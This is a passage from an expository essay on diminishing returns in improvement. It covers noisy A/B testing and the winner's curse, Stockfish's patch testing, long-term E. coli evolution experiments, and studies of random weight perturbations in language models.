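The test is equally strict in every row, but when only one candidate in twenty is helpful, more than half of the accepted changes do nothing. A stricter test can fix this. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.26% brings the share of accepted changes that help back to 94%, and keeping 80% power then takes only about twice as many questions. Shrinking gains are a bigger problem, because halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed.

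The value of careful testing also depends on what share of the candidate changes are good. Suppose every change adds or removes one point, and a developer tests each version on 200 separate questions and keeps whichever scores higher. The standard error of the difference in scores is 5 points, so the developer keeps about 58% of the good changes and 42% of the bad ones. If half the candidates are good, the system gains 0.08 points per test on average, which is about 40 times as much progress per question as with a careful test using 39,200 questions per version. But if only one candidate in twenty is good, the quick test makes the system worse by an average of 0.37 points each time, while the careful test still improves it slowly. A developer may therefore do well with quick tests early on and need larger ones later.

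### Winners look better than they are

A change that passes a noisy test probably had some good luck, so its measured gain tends to be larger than its true gain. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If the true gain is 2.8 standard errors, a change has an 80% chance of passing, and the measured gains of the changes that pass are about 13% too high on average. If the true gain is one standard error, only 17% of changes pass, and their measured gains average 2.5 times the true gain.

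Kohavi and colleagues discuss an extreme case from a website that collects marketing experiments. Three of 82 visitors to the old version of a page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, and the site reported a 337% improvement. The result was statistically significant, but at the old page's success rate, reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 41,600 visitors per version. The three researchers had never seen an improvement close to 337% in the tens of thousands of experiments they had worked on, so they concluded that the result was probably false.

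Adding up the measured gains of accepted changes overstates total progress, as *MUSE* (2025) notes, citing work by Lee and Shen. The overstatement is worst when gains are small compared with the noise, so it can hide a slowdown.

Noise can also make progress appear to slow. Suppose a keep-or-discard loop tests 1,000 versions that are all equally good and keeps a version whenever it beats the best score so far. The tenth version has a 10% chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. In the log, successes become rarer and gains get smaller, although the system's true quality never changes. If each score has a standard error of one point, the final record is about 3.2 points too high on average. A new version that is truly one point better then has only about a 1% chance of beating that record. If the loop retests the current version alongside each candidate and compares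 the two new scores, the better version has about a 76% chance of winning.

### Wearing out a test

Retesting on the same questions doesn't help, because a version that got lucky on them will get lucky again. For example, a program might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions from a table of random guesses. As in the switch panel example, its developer reverses one randomly chosen answer at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. After about 6,800 tries the program scores 100%, but it still gets only half of any new questions right.

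A real change affects many answers, including answers to questions outside the test, so a test normally becomes unreliable much more slowly than this. But every decision to keep a change because of its score gives the system a little information about the test's questions. After thousands of decisions, the score may have risen much more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

An overused test can also make improvement look slower than it is. Once the guessing program has reached 100%, a program that can answer 80% of all such questions without guessing scores 80% and ranks below it. A developer can avoid both errors by drawing new questions, or by reserving some for occasional checks and not using the results to decide which changes to keep.

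### Experiments on websites

Technology companies have tested small changes on a very large scale using *A/B tests*, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of how often tested changes are true improvements, then calculated how many of the apparent successes would be false. They used a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, because half the false alarms in a two-sided 5% test look like losses.

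| Organization or source | Success rate | False successes at 80% power | False successes at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Bing's success rate is less than half of Microsoft's. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi* quotes an interview in which Kohavi called Bing "a much more optimized domain", where about 85% of experiments failed. That fits the claim that success becomes rarer as a product improves. But the table compares different products, whose teams may have tried different kinds of changes. Kohavi and colleagues also warn that the companies may have counted successes in different ways. Success rates from a single product over many years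 would be better evidence.

Even such a series could mislead if it counted only apparent wins. At 80% power and a 2.5% false-alarm rate, a company records wins in 18% of its tests when 20% of its ideas help, and in 3.3% when only 1% help. The recorded success rate falls by a factor of only 5.5 when the true rate falls by a factor of 20. Kohavi and Chen describe ways to estimate the true rate from the recorded one, using examples from the travel company Expedia and from Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software.

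Companies can also repeat tests with doubtful results. Kohavi wrote in a comment on the 2022 paper that Airbnb's search team accepted a result only if the probability of chance alone producing one at least as large was below 1%. The team repeated the experiment if that probability was between 1% and 10%.

### A chess program and a billion games

Stockfish is a free chess program, far stronger than any human player, and volunteers improve it mainly through small changes to its code, called *patches*. A system named Fishtest plays the patched version against the current one on computers lent by other volunteers. Developers measure the gain in *Elo*, the rating scale used in chess. Between nearly equal players, one extra Elo point raises the expected score by only about 0.14 percentage points, so a patch that gains one or two points is very hard to detect.

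When Fishtest began, each patch had to pass a test of 16,000 fast games and then one of 60,000 slower games, according to lucasart's *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. Fishtest now uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Developers choose two possible gains, such as 0 and 2 points, and the program keeps calculating how likely the results are under each. The patch passes when the results are 19 times likelier under the larger gain, and fails when they are 19 times likelier under the smaller one. This keeps the chance of each kind of error near 5%, and clearly bad patches fail quickly.

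Fishtest also scores games in pairs, which saves substantial testing, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits from the better side. In the results of one 2025 patch, posted on the forum page *Stockfish*, pairing reduced the variance by about 63%, so the test needed little more than a third as many games as it would have without pairing.

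That patch was worth about 1.3 Elo points. It passed one test after 74,918 games and a stricter one after 111,706. A separate run of 30,000 games put its gain at 1.26 points, give or take 2.0, which on its own wouldn't show that the patch helped. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20131227-1746* records a 2013 patch that passed its short test after 18,331 games. The two tests used different units for their limits, and the length of a sequential test depends partly on luck, so this comparison is only weak evidence that testing now takes more games.

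Developers of stronger chess programs usually test for smaller gains. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, developers of most programs test for a gain of 10 rating points against a gain of 0. The target is 5 points for the top 200 programs, 3 for the top 30 and 2 for Stockfish's short test. Other things being equal, a test for a 2-point gain takes about 25 times as long as a test for a 10-point gain.

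For version 15, the Stockfish developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year, about five million for each change kept. A patch that makes no difference has a 5% chance of passing each test, and so about a 0.25% chance of passing both. With two tests, only about 33 useless changes would have got through, or about a sixth of the 200, even if every rejected change had made no difference. This estimate is too low if many patches help in fast games but not in slow ones, because those patches have a better chance of passing the first test.

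One overall figure can't show whether the pass rate fell as Stockfish got stronger. A developer in the 2017 forum thread *Stockfish no progress in 2month and half , why ?* suggested making the tests stricter if the success rate was falling, but gave no counts. Stricter tests would themselves lower the pass rate, so a fair comparison would need the same test for old and new patches.

The thread also shows how easily people can mistake noise for a plateau. Over two months, Stockfish's measured lead over an earlier release rose only from about 27 points to 29. The user who started the discussion expected a much larger rise, because he or she thought more than ten patches worth 1 or 2 points each had passed. Another user checked the records and listed only four patches meant to add strength, since many of the others simplified the code. Four such patches would add 4 to 8 points at face value,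 and less after allowing for the winner's curse. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* puts the error in the difference between two such measurements at 2 to 3 points, so the small rise was weak evidence of a slowdown.

The same page describes both biases discussed above. The measured gains of accepted patches add up to more than the progress measured in later tests. Patches that suit Fishtest's collection of openings are also more likely to pass, and may do worse with other openings. To limit lucky passes, the developers generally allow only four or five tries at one idea. A useless idea tried five times would have about a 23% chance of passing a single test at least once.

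Later Stockfish releases kept improving. Version 15 was 36 points stronger than version 14, version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and version 19 added up to 44 more. These gains don't show that each improvement took the same effort, and they didn't all come from small patches, since versions 18 and 19 both introduced new neural network designs.

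## What long experiments on evolving organisms show

Microbes allow a cleaner test of Minsky's paradox than chess programs or websites. Their mutations are random, and researchers can keep the standard for success fixed by keeping the environment the same. The longest experiment of this kind began in February 1988, when the American biologist Richard Lenski put *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in 12 flasks.

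Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask of sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can later thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. *Fitness* is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's when they grow together. At a fitness of 1.5, the descendants double three times while the ancestor doubles twice. After several pauses and moves, the experiment resumed in September 2025 at 82,000 generations, according to Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025).

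### Slower gains, but no ceiling so far

Biologists often assumed that a population in a constant environment would run out of improvements. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* (2007), Silander, Tenaillon and Chao called a plateau in fitness "the most consistent result" of more than two decades of experimental evolution. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to the first 50,000 generations of the *E. coli* experiment. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, where *w* is fitness and *t* is the number of generations:

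hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

power law: *w* = (1 + 0.00515*t*)<sup>0.095</sup>

The hyperbola levels off at a fitness of about 1.70. The power law has no upper limit, but in the long run each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%.

| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
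| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbola did. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, whereas the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new contests with nine of the populations. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, average fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola. These results count against that hyperbola, but they can't rule out a higher ceiling that the bacteria have yet to approach. Under the fitted power law, which has no ceiling, the bacteria would still need about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, to reach a fitness of 2.

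The experiment strongly supports the claim that progress per unit of effort falls. The food and daily routine stay the same, so a generation is a reasonable unit of effort. Fitness rose by about 46% over the first 10,000 generations, according to the fitted curve, but by only 2.7% between 50,000 and 60,000. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes a similar slowdown in earlier work on yeast. The result doesn't seem to depend on how researchers measure fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the *E. coli* results per daily growth cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the ranking of the 12 populations changed at almost every time point.

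Populations that mutate more often gain even less fitness per mutation. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original rate. They were fitter than the other six, but between 40,000 and 60,000 generations their fitness rose by only slightly more, 5.9% on average compared with 4.7%. One reason is that they also acquired more harmful mutations. Another is *clonal interference*, in which lineages with different helpful mutations compete in the same flask. Bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes, so when one lineage takes over, the helpful mutations in the others are lost.

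Low fitness didn't always make improvement easier. The least fit of the nine populations also improved least, by 2.5%. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it had reached a part of the fitness landscape where fewer or smaller improvements were available. The population had acquired unusually many mutations from a piece of DNA that copies itself into genes, and such insertions tend to disrupt genes more than ordinary mutations do. The researchers haven't shown that these insertions limited its improvement.

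### Fewer mutations help, but no more do harm

Fitness curves include only the mutations that spread, so they can't give the success rate. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024), Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured it by inserting a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants, usually disabling a gene. They grew the mutants together and used DNA sequencing to track which became more common. The table shows their results for one population.

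| | Ancestor | 2,000 generations | 15,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate fitness | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Insertions that helped | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Insertions that did harm | 20.5% | 21.0% | 19.6% |
| Insertions with no detectable effect | 72.7% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

The success rate fell by more than half, while the share of harmful changes barely changed. A second population gave very similar results. These results contradict Minsky's paradox as he worded it, which predicts a rising share of harmful changes. But they fit well with his restatement, that further improvements become harder to discover.

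Couce and colleagues also tested bacteria from 50,000 generations. Using a stricter definition of a helpful mutation, they found that the share of helpful mutations had fallen from 0.9% to 0.5%. The average effect of an insertion showed no consistent trend, since it was more harmful than in the ancestor in three populations and less harmful in two. The one sign of growing fragility was that more genes became essential for survival than stopped being essential, excluding a population that had duplicated hundreds of genes.

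The helpful mutations at 2,000 generations were mostly different from those at the start. Only 5.9% of the insertions that helped the ancestor still helped its descendants, while about 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. Most of the insertions that helped the descendants would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor.

Only a few helpful mutations had spread by 2,000 generations, yet they made nearly all the others useless. The main explanation therefore can't be the one from the switch panel, where improvements become rarer because each switch needs fixing only once. Couce and colleagues propose that many of the original helpful mutations had the same effect. For example, if several mutations each shut down the same wasteful process, the others save no energy once one has spread. New opportunities replaced some of the old ones, which helps explain how the bacteria kept improving.

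These percentages apply only to insertions, which usually disable genes, and not to subtler mutations that adjust how a gene works. The test also leaves out insertions that killed the cell before the contest began.

Experiments on other organisms also support the finding that success rates fall as fitness rises. Silander and colleagues kept populations of viruses that infect bacteria so small that chance outweighed selection, and fitness declined until it reached a plateau. The most important change during the decline was a large increase in the rate of helpful mutations. The plateau resembles the break-even level in the earlier example of software tests.

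Plants show the same pattern outdoors. Stearns and Fenster (2016), in *Fisher's geometric model predicts the effects of random mutations*, used chemicals to cause mutations in 19 lines of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant common in genetics research. They planted the mutants beside unmutated plants in two habitats in the eastern United States. Mutations were more likely to help the less fit lines, as Fisher's formula predicts for lines further from the optimum. If a line's unmutated plants happen to grow badly, its mutants can look like improvements, so this kind of comparison needs careful analysis.

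### The same mutation helps a fitter strain less

Researchers can test for shrinking gains by putting the same mutation into several strains. In *diminishing-returns epistasis*, a helpful mutation gives a smaller benefit in a fitter strain. (Epistasis means interaction between mutations.) *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* cites studies by Chou and colleagues (2011), Khan and colleagues (2011) and Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2014) as evidence for such relationships between a strain's fitness and the effects of mutations.

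Khan and colleagues studied the first five mutations that spread through one of Lenski's populations and found that they helped fitter strains less. Couce and colleagues point out that these five were unlikely to harm one another, because natural selection had favoured them in combination. Testing only successful combinations may therefore understate how much benefit helpful mutations in general lose. In the insertion experiment, most of the helpful mutations stopped helping altogether.

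The size of a mutation's benefit also depends on the conditions of the test. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the benefits of five common mutations from Lenski's experiment change with how common the mutant is in the flask. Fink and Manhart found in simulations that the apparent interaction between two mutations can depend on the unit of time. If two mutations each shorten the delay before bacteria start growing, their benefits add up when measured per daily cycle but seem to reinforce each other when measured per generation, because the shorter cycle contains fewer generations. Diminishing returns are therefore harder to measure than a falling success rate.

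The matching idea for harmful mutations is *increasing costs*, meaning that they do more damage in fitter strains. The evidence is mixed. Couce and colleagues describe an experiment with 91 insertions in yeast strains whose fitness varied by about 20%. Harmful insertions did significantly more damage in the fitter strains, unlike in *E. coli*. This may be because the yeast strains were offspring of two distantly related parents, whereas the bacteria had adapted step by step to the environment in which the researchers tested them.

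### Why the gains slow down

When a population's fitness rises more slowly over time, the curve alone can't show whether beneficial mutations are becoming rarer or smaller in effect. In the model in Orr's *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (2002), every new mutant's fitness is drawn from the same distribution, however fit its parent is. As the population improves, fewer mutants are fitter than it is. If the upper tail of the distribution is exponential, the mutants that are fitter exceed the population's fitness by the same average amount as before.

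A small change to this model reproduces the *E. coli* curve. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of fitness, and suppose that *x*, instead of fitness itself, has the exponential tail. Let *m* be the average rise in *x* per success, and *r* the number of successes per generation at the start. The success rate then falls in proportion to e<sup>−*x*/*m*</sup>, so

rise in *x* per generation = *rm*e<sup>−*x*/*m*</sup>, which gives *w* = (1 + *rt*)<sup>*m*</sup>

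Wiser and colleagues fitted this power law, with *r* = 0.00515 and *m* = 0.095. The average curve is therefore compatible with gains that never shrink.

The individual populations fit this model less well. All nine improved between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, by between 2.5% and 7.6%. If every mutant were a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, the best one from 60,000 generations would have a two-thirds chance of appearing in the first 40,000. About six of the nine populations should therefore have made no progress after that, while the others improved by 10% or more on average. The steady share of harmful insertions also counts against the model, because under it a fitter parent should be more likely to produce a mutant worse than itself.

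Smaller gains explain the steady improvement better. According to Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), helpful mutations in the first 2,000 generations were large enough to make fitness rise in visible steps. Lenski also notes that a simple model with diminishing returns and clonal interference produces a power law. So the *E. coli* evidence supports all three claims: the success rate, the gain per success, and progress per generation all fell. The evidence for shrinking gains is less direct than the count of helpful insertions.

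Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, examine a possible cause of diminishing returns. In their model, an organism is only as fit as its worst trait. Suppose four traits limit fitness to 0.60, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.84. Fitness is then 0.60, and only improving the first trait can raise it. Repairing that trait completely raises fitness by 20%, to 0.72, where the second trait becomes the limit. Repairing the second trait then adds 11%, and repairing the third adds 5%.

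In the same example, a harmful mutation can do more damage as fitness rises. A mutation that lowers the fourth trait from 0.84 to 0.76 has no effect while another trait limits fitness to 0.60 or 0.72. Once fitness has reached 0.80, the same mutation lowers it to 0.76, a loss of 5%.

A mutation's chance of helping also depends on the number of traits. If a mutation affects *k* of *n* traits chosen at random, its chance of affecting the weakest one is *k*/*n*. With 100 traits and mutations that each change only one, 99% of mutations miss the weakest trait and can't help. Mutations that affect more traits reach the weakest one more often but are also more likely to damage another. Labourel and colleagues calculate that adding traits lowers the fitness a population can maintain by about as much as in Fisher's model. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show how often a single trait limits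 real organisms.

### What doesn't carry over to designed systems

Unlike natural selection, an engineer can deliberately target a system's weakest part, for example by timing each part of a slow program and speeding up the slowest. Returns still diminish, because speeding up one part helps less once another part causes most of the delay.

An engineer can also switch to a different kind of change when the usual kind stops working. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, explain that helpful mutations run out fastest among the types an organism produces most often. In theory, a population that starts producing types that were rare before should find helpful mutations more often. *E. coli* can shift its mix of mutations only through further evolution, whereas a programmer who has run out of small speed improvements can decide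 to try a new algorithm.

The steady share of harmful mutations may not hold for designed systems either. Nearly three-quarters of the insertions had no detectable effect on the ancestor, even though most disabled a gene. That is about twice the share Schulte and colleagues measured for random edits to software. The two figures measure different kinds of damage, but they give no reason to expect designed systems to tolerate random changes as well as bacteria do.

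Lenski's bacteria mostly kept improving at living on the same sugar, but after about 31,000 generations one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start. Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out of their fitness comparison because the usual contests no longer measured its fitness properly. Designers can change what a system is for on purpose, as when a company adds a new use to a product, and this may make easy improvements available again.

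## Random changes to the weights of trained neural networks

As Lenski's bacteria became fitter, a smaller share of their random mutations helped. Language models seem to show the opposite. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of trained models and found many changes that improved the large models but hardly any that improved the small ones. The large models were already better, so this looks like a direct counterexample to Minsky's paradox.

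A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks, usually with gradients, because a random direction among billions of weights is normally a very poor substitute. Gan and Isola tried random directions anyway. They took a trained model with weights θ and added to each weight a random number with standard deviation σ. If *s* is the model's score on a task and ε is the noise, their *solution density* is

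δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*]

This is the probability that a perturbed copy beats the original by a margin of at least *m*. With *m* = 0, it differs from the success rate only in that it also counts copies that tie with the original.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, making 500 perturbed copies of each with σ set to 0.001. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

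If every weight counted as a separate dimension, Fisher's formula would predict a much lower success rate for a model with 64 times as many weights, and it would never predict a rate above one half.

Part of the answer is how improvements are counted. A copy whose changes make no real difference will match or beat the original's score about half the time, or slightly more often if ties are common. All the copies are also compared with the same original score, so if the original was unlucky on the test questions, most of them will look better. A density of 60% is therefore not far from what harmless noise would produce, and much of the rise from 0% may mean only that large models tolerate noise that damages small ones. But this can't easily explain the whole trend, because the share of copies that gained at least 5% also rose with model size.

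Results in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the original model scored low by chance on the 200 questions used to select among its perturbed copies. The researchers perturbed single components of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. For several components, 92 to 98% of the copies beat the original on those questions. But on 200 new Countdown puzzles, copies with random noise in all their weights averaged 69.4%, against 67.7% for the original, a difference of three or four puzzles.

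### Five thousand guesses and a vote

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies then answer every new question, and RandOpt returns their most common answer.

They compared RandOpt with three established methods, giving each the same amount of computing for training. Two of these, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. The third, evolution strategies, repeatedly moves the weights towards an average of random perturbations, weighted by how well each scored. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

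| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies plus a vote | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, classifying chemical reactions | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
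| OLMo-3 7B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 89.5 |

RandOpt beats PPO and GRPO in every row except the chemistry one. But it answers each question 50 times, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answer once. When Gan and Isola used voting with those models too, the models reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3, which closes more than half the gap.

A vote among copies can be much more accurate than any single copy. If each copy is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer usually gets the most votes. Minsky's claim depends on whether any single copy is much better than the original, and RandOpt's success therefore doesn't show that one is.

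Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains, then tested whether they could get them without changing any weights. They added a fixed set of random numbers to the scores the model gives each possible next word. Each set of numbers served as one "copy", and they selected 50 and took a vote as before. Across 28 combinations of model and task, they found no statistically significant difference from RandOpt in 22, while the new method did better in three and worse in three.

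Even the selection step was often unnecessary. With OLMo-3 on Countdown, a simple vote among 50 randomly sampled answers from the original model scored 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. (Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for such a vote.) Selection mattered more for weak models, because their unselected answers are too unreliable for voting to help as much. These experiments show that RandOpt could work without better versions nearby in weight space, but they don't rule out such versions, and they only cover models with up to 7 billion weights.

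### The best single copy

A fairer test of Minsky's claim is to pick the best copy and try it alone on new questions. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, using the best of 1,000 randomly changed copies and averaging over five runs. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain on the questions used for selection | Gain on new questions |
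|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | +8.7 | +6.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | +13.6 | +2.4 |
| Countdown, 3B | +13.7 | +3.4 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems), 1.5B | +5.3 | −1.2 |

Most of the best copy's apparent gain usually disappears on new questions, as the winner's curse predicts. If all 1,000 copies were as good as the original, but each had different results on 10% of 200 questions, the luckiest would still beat the original by about 7 points. Dufour and colleagues found the same problem in OLMo-3, where the best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it and 2.4 on new ones.

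Still, some of the gains in the table are real improvements from a single random change. They are largest where the original model had the most room to improve. The smallest model solved only 0.35% of the new Countdown puzzles before the change.

Cendra and colleagues also tried a directed search, which used the scores of earlier copies to choose the next one. With 200 copies, it roughly matched or beat 1,000 random guesses in most settings. On MATH-500, the models it chose scored higher than any other method's on the questions used for selection, but worse than the original models on new questions. When there are no real improvements to find, a better search picks models that got luckier on the selection questions.

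If the selected perturbations had helpful parts, averaging them should bring those out, as in the "genetic repair" of evolutionary algorithms. Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of the selected copies and got a model that scored within 2 points of the original on six of seven tasks. On the seventh, the chemistry task, the averaged model scored exactly what it would have by always giving the most common answer. The selected copies evidently shared few helpful changes.

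### Formatting and specialists

Some of the gains come from changes in how a model presents its answers. Gan and Isola checked this for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, where a program accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. RandOpt made 31.3% of all the answers newly correct. In 19.0%, the original model had solved the problem but written the answer in the wrong format, and in the other 12.3% it had got the problem wrong. Another 0.7% went from right to wrong. Formatting repairs made up about three-fifths of the newly correct answers, and they were also a large share of GRPO's gains.

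Fixing formatting errors counts as an improvement under the test's rules. But a small change to the weights can easily fix these errors, and a model that already follows the format has none left to fix.

Gan and Isola also report that the perturbed copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. They scored 500 copies on seven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They then ranked the copies on each task and calculated 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. This measure is 0 if the same copies do best at everything and 1 if performance on one task doesn't predict performance on the others. It rose steadily with model size.

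Unrelated rankings make all-round improvements rare. If 60% of changes match or beat the original on each of seven tasks, and the tasks are independent, only about 3% do so on all seven. Someone who required a copy to pass on all seven tasks would therefore reject nearly every change that looked good on one. Unrelated rankings don't prove that specialists get worse at other tasks, though, because a copy can rank low among the copies and still beat the original.

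### Why some behaviours are easy to hit

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer an explanation for the helpful changes. They found that adapting a model to a task mostly pushes its internal activity in one direction, whatever the question. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, applying such a push by adding one fixed list of numbers at each layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a standard way of training the weights and 62.0% with no adaptation.

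On this account, the model already has the skill and the push only switches it on, which a range of pushes can do. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, at least half the benefit typically survived when the researchers made the push between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original length, or turned it by up to 50 degrees. A random change to the weights helps if its effect falls within this range, so behaviours with wider ranges should be easier to find by chance.

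They tested the prediction with a stricter version of Gan and Isola's search. For each model and task, they made 300 perturbed copies at each of several noise levels, chose the best 20 on one set of questions and retested those 20 on another. A copy counted as an expert only if it still produced fluent text and scored at least 10 points higher than the original in the retest. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had at least one expert, but on average only 20% of the retested copies qualified.

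| Model | Retested copies that were experts on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | at most 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 12% |

These figures don't rise steadily with size. One reason may be that Gröger and colleagues set the noise separately for each model, according to how much it disturbed the model's internal activity, whereas Gan and Isola used the same σ for all models. Another is that strong models have less to gain, since a model that already solves more than 90% of the problems can't gain 10 points.

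Experts were much rarer for the nine behaviours. The search found them in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and all 12 involved writing bullet points or copying the input, sometimes under a condition. No model had an expert for answering in French, talking like a pirate or playing a grumpy critic, the behaviours with the narrowest regions. The share of combinations with an expert rose from 0% in the quarter with the narrowest regions to 17% in the quarter with the widest.

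This only partly supports the explanation. The regions describe pushes to a network's internal activity, not changes to its weights. Behaviours with wide regions are also the ones that models learn best, so a behaviour being easy might explain both its wide region and its discovery by chance. The experts on GSM8K also mostly pushed the model in a rather different direction from the trained push. The typical angle between them was about 77 degrees, well outside the 50 degrees within which half the benefit survived for the nine behaviours. A fixed push trained to imitate the experts reproduced only 48% of their improvement.

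### Longer training can make a network more fragile

Developers can also improve a network by training it for longer instead of making it larger. Adding noise to the weights then does more harm as the model improves. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They then added random noise to the weights and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

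Without added noise, longer training always lowered a model's perplexity. But the same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Beyond a certain point, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of more training, so longer-trained models performed worse with noise than shorter-trained ones. The perplexity scale doesn't create this pattern, because an equal loss in prediction multiplies perplexity by the same factor and so would have added less to a better model's lower perplexity.

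Directed changes to the weights, made by further training, did similar damage. After training to follow instructions, a version of the model OLMo-1B first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than a version first trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may appear later in larger models or not at all.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) offers two possible reasons, both labeled as speculation, why a change of the same size does more damage as training continues. The loss landscape may curve more sharply around the network. Features learned late may also depend on ones learned early, so damage to the early ones spreads.

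Other experiments test whether a small change alters the course of later training, which doesn't necessarily make the network worse. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made two copies of a network, perturbed one and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to make the copies end up clearly different. Pretrained networks could withstand changes many times larger. But in some language models, longer pretraining made the copies diverge more when the researchers adapted them to a new task.

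Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* that sensitivity can also vary a lot within one run. They made a tiny change to a small model's weights after 2,000 training steps and then continued training. The change altered 28 of 200 answers on a two-choice test, but accuracy stayed at 56%, so it must have fixed 14 answers and broken 14. The same change after 4,000 steps altered none. In this short run, the later, better model was more stable, so fragility doesn't always grow with training.

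### Good on average or good at this task

The two main findings are compatible because the groups measured different scores. Springer and colleagues measured how well models predict general text, which pretraining had optimised, while Gan and Isola measured performance on particular tasks, which pretraining had not directly targeted. Gan and Isola point out that a model's weights can perform poorly on one task while being at or near the best point for predicting text overall.

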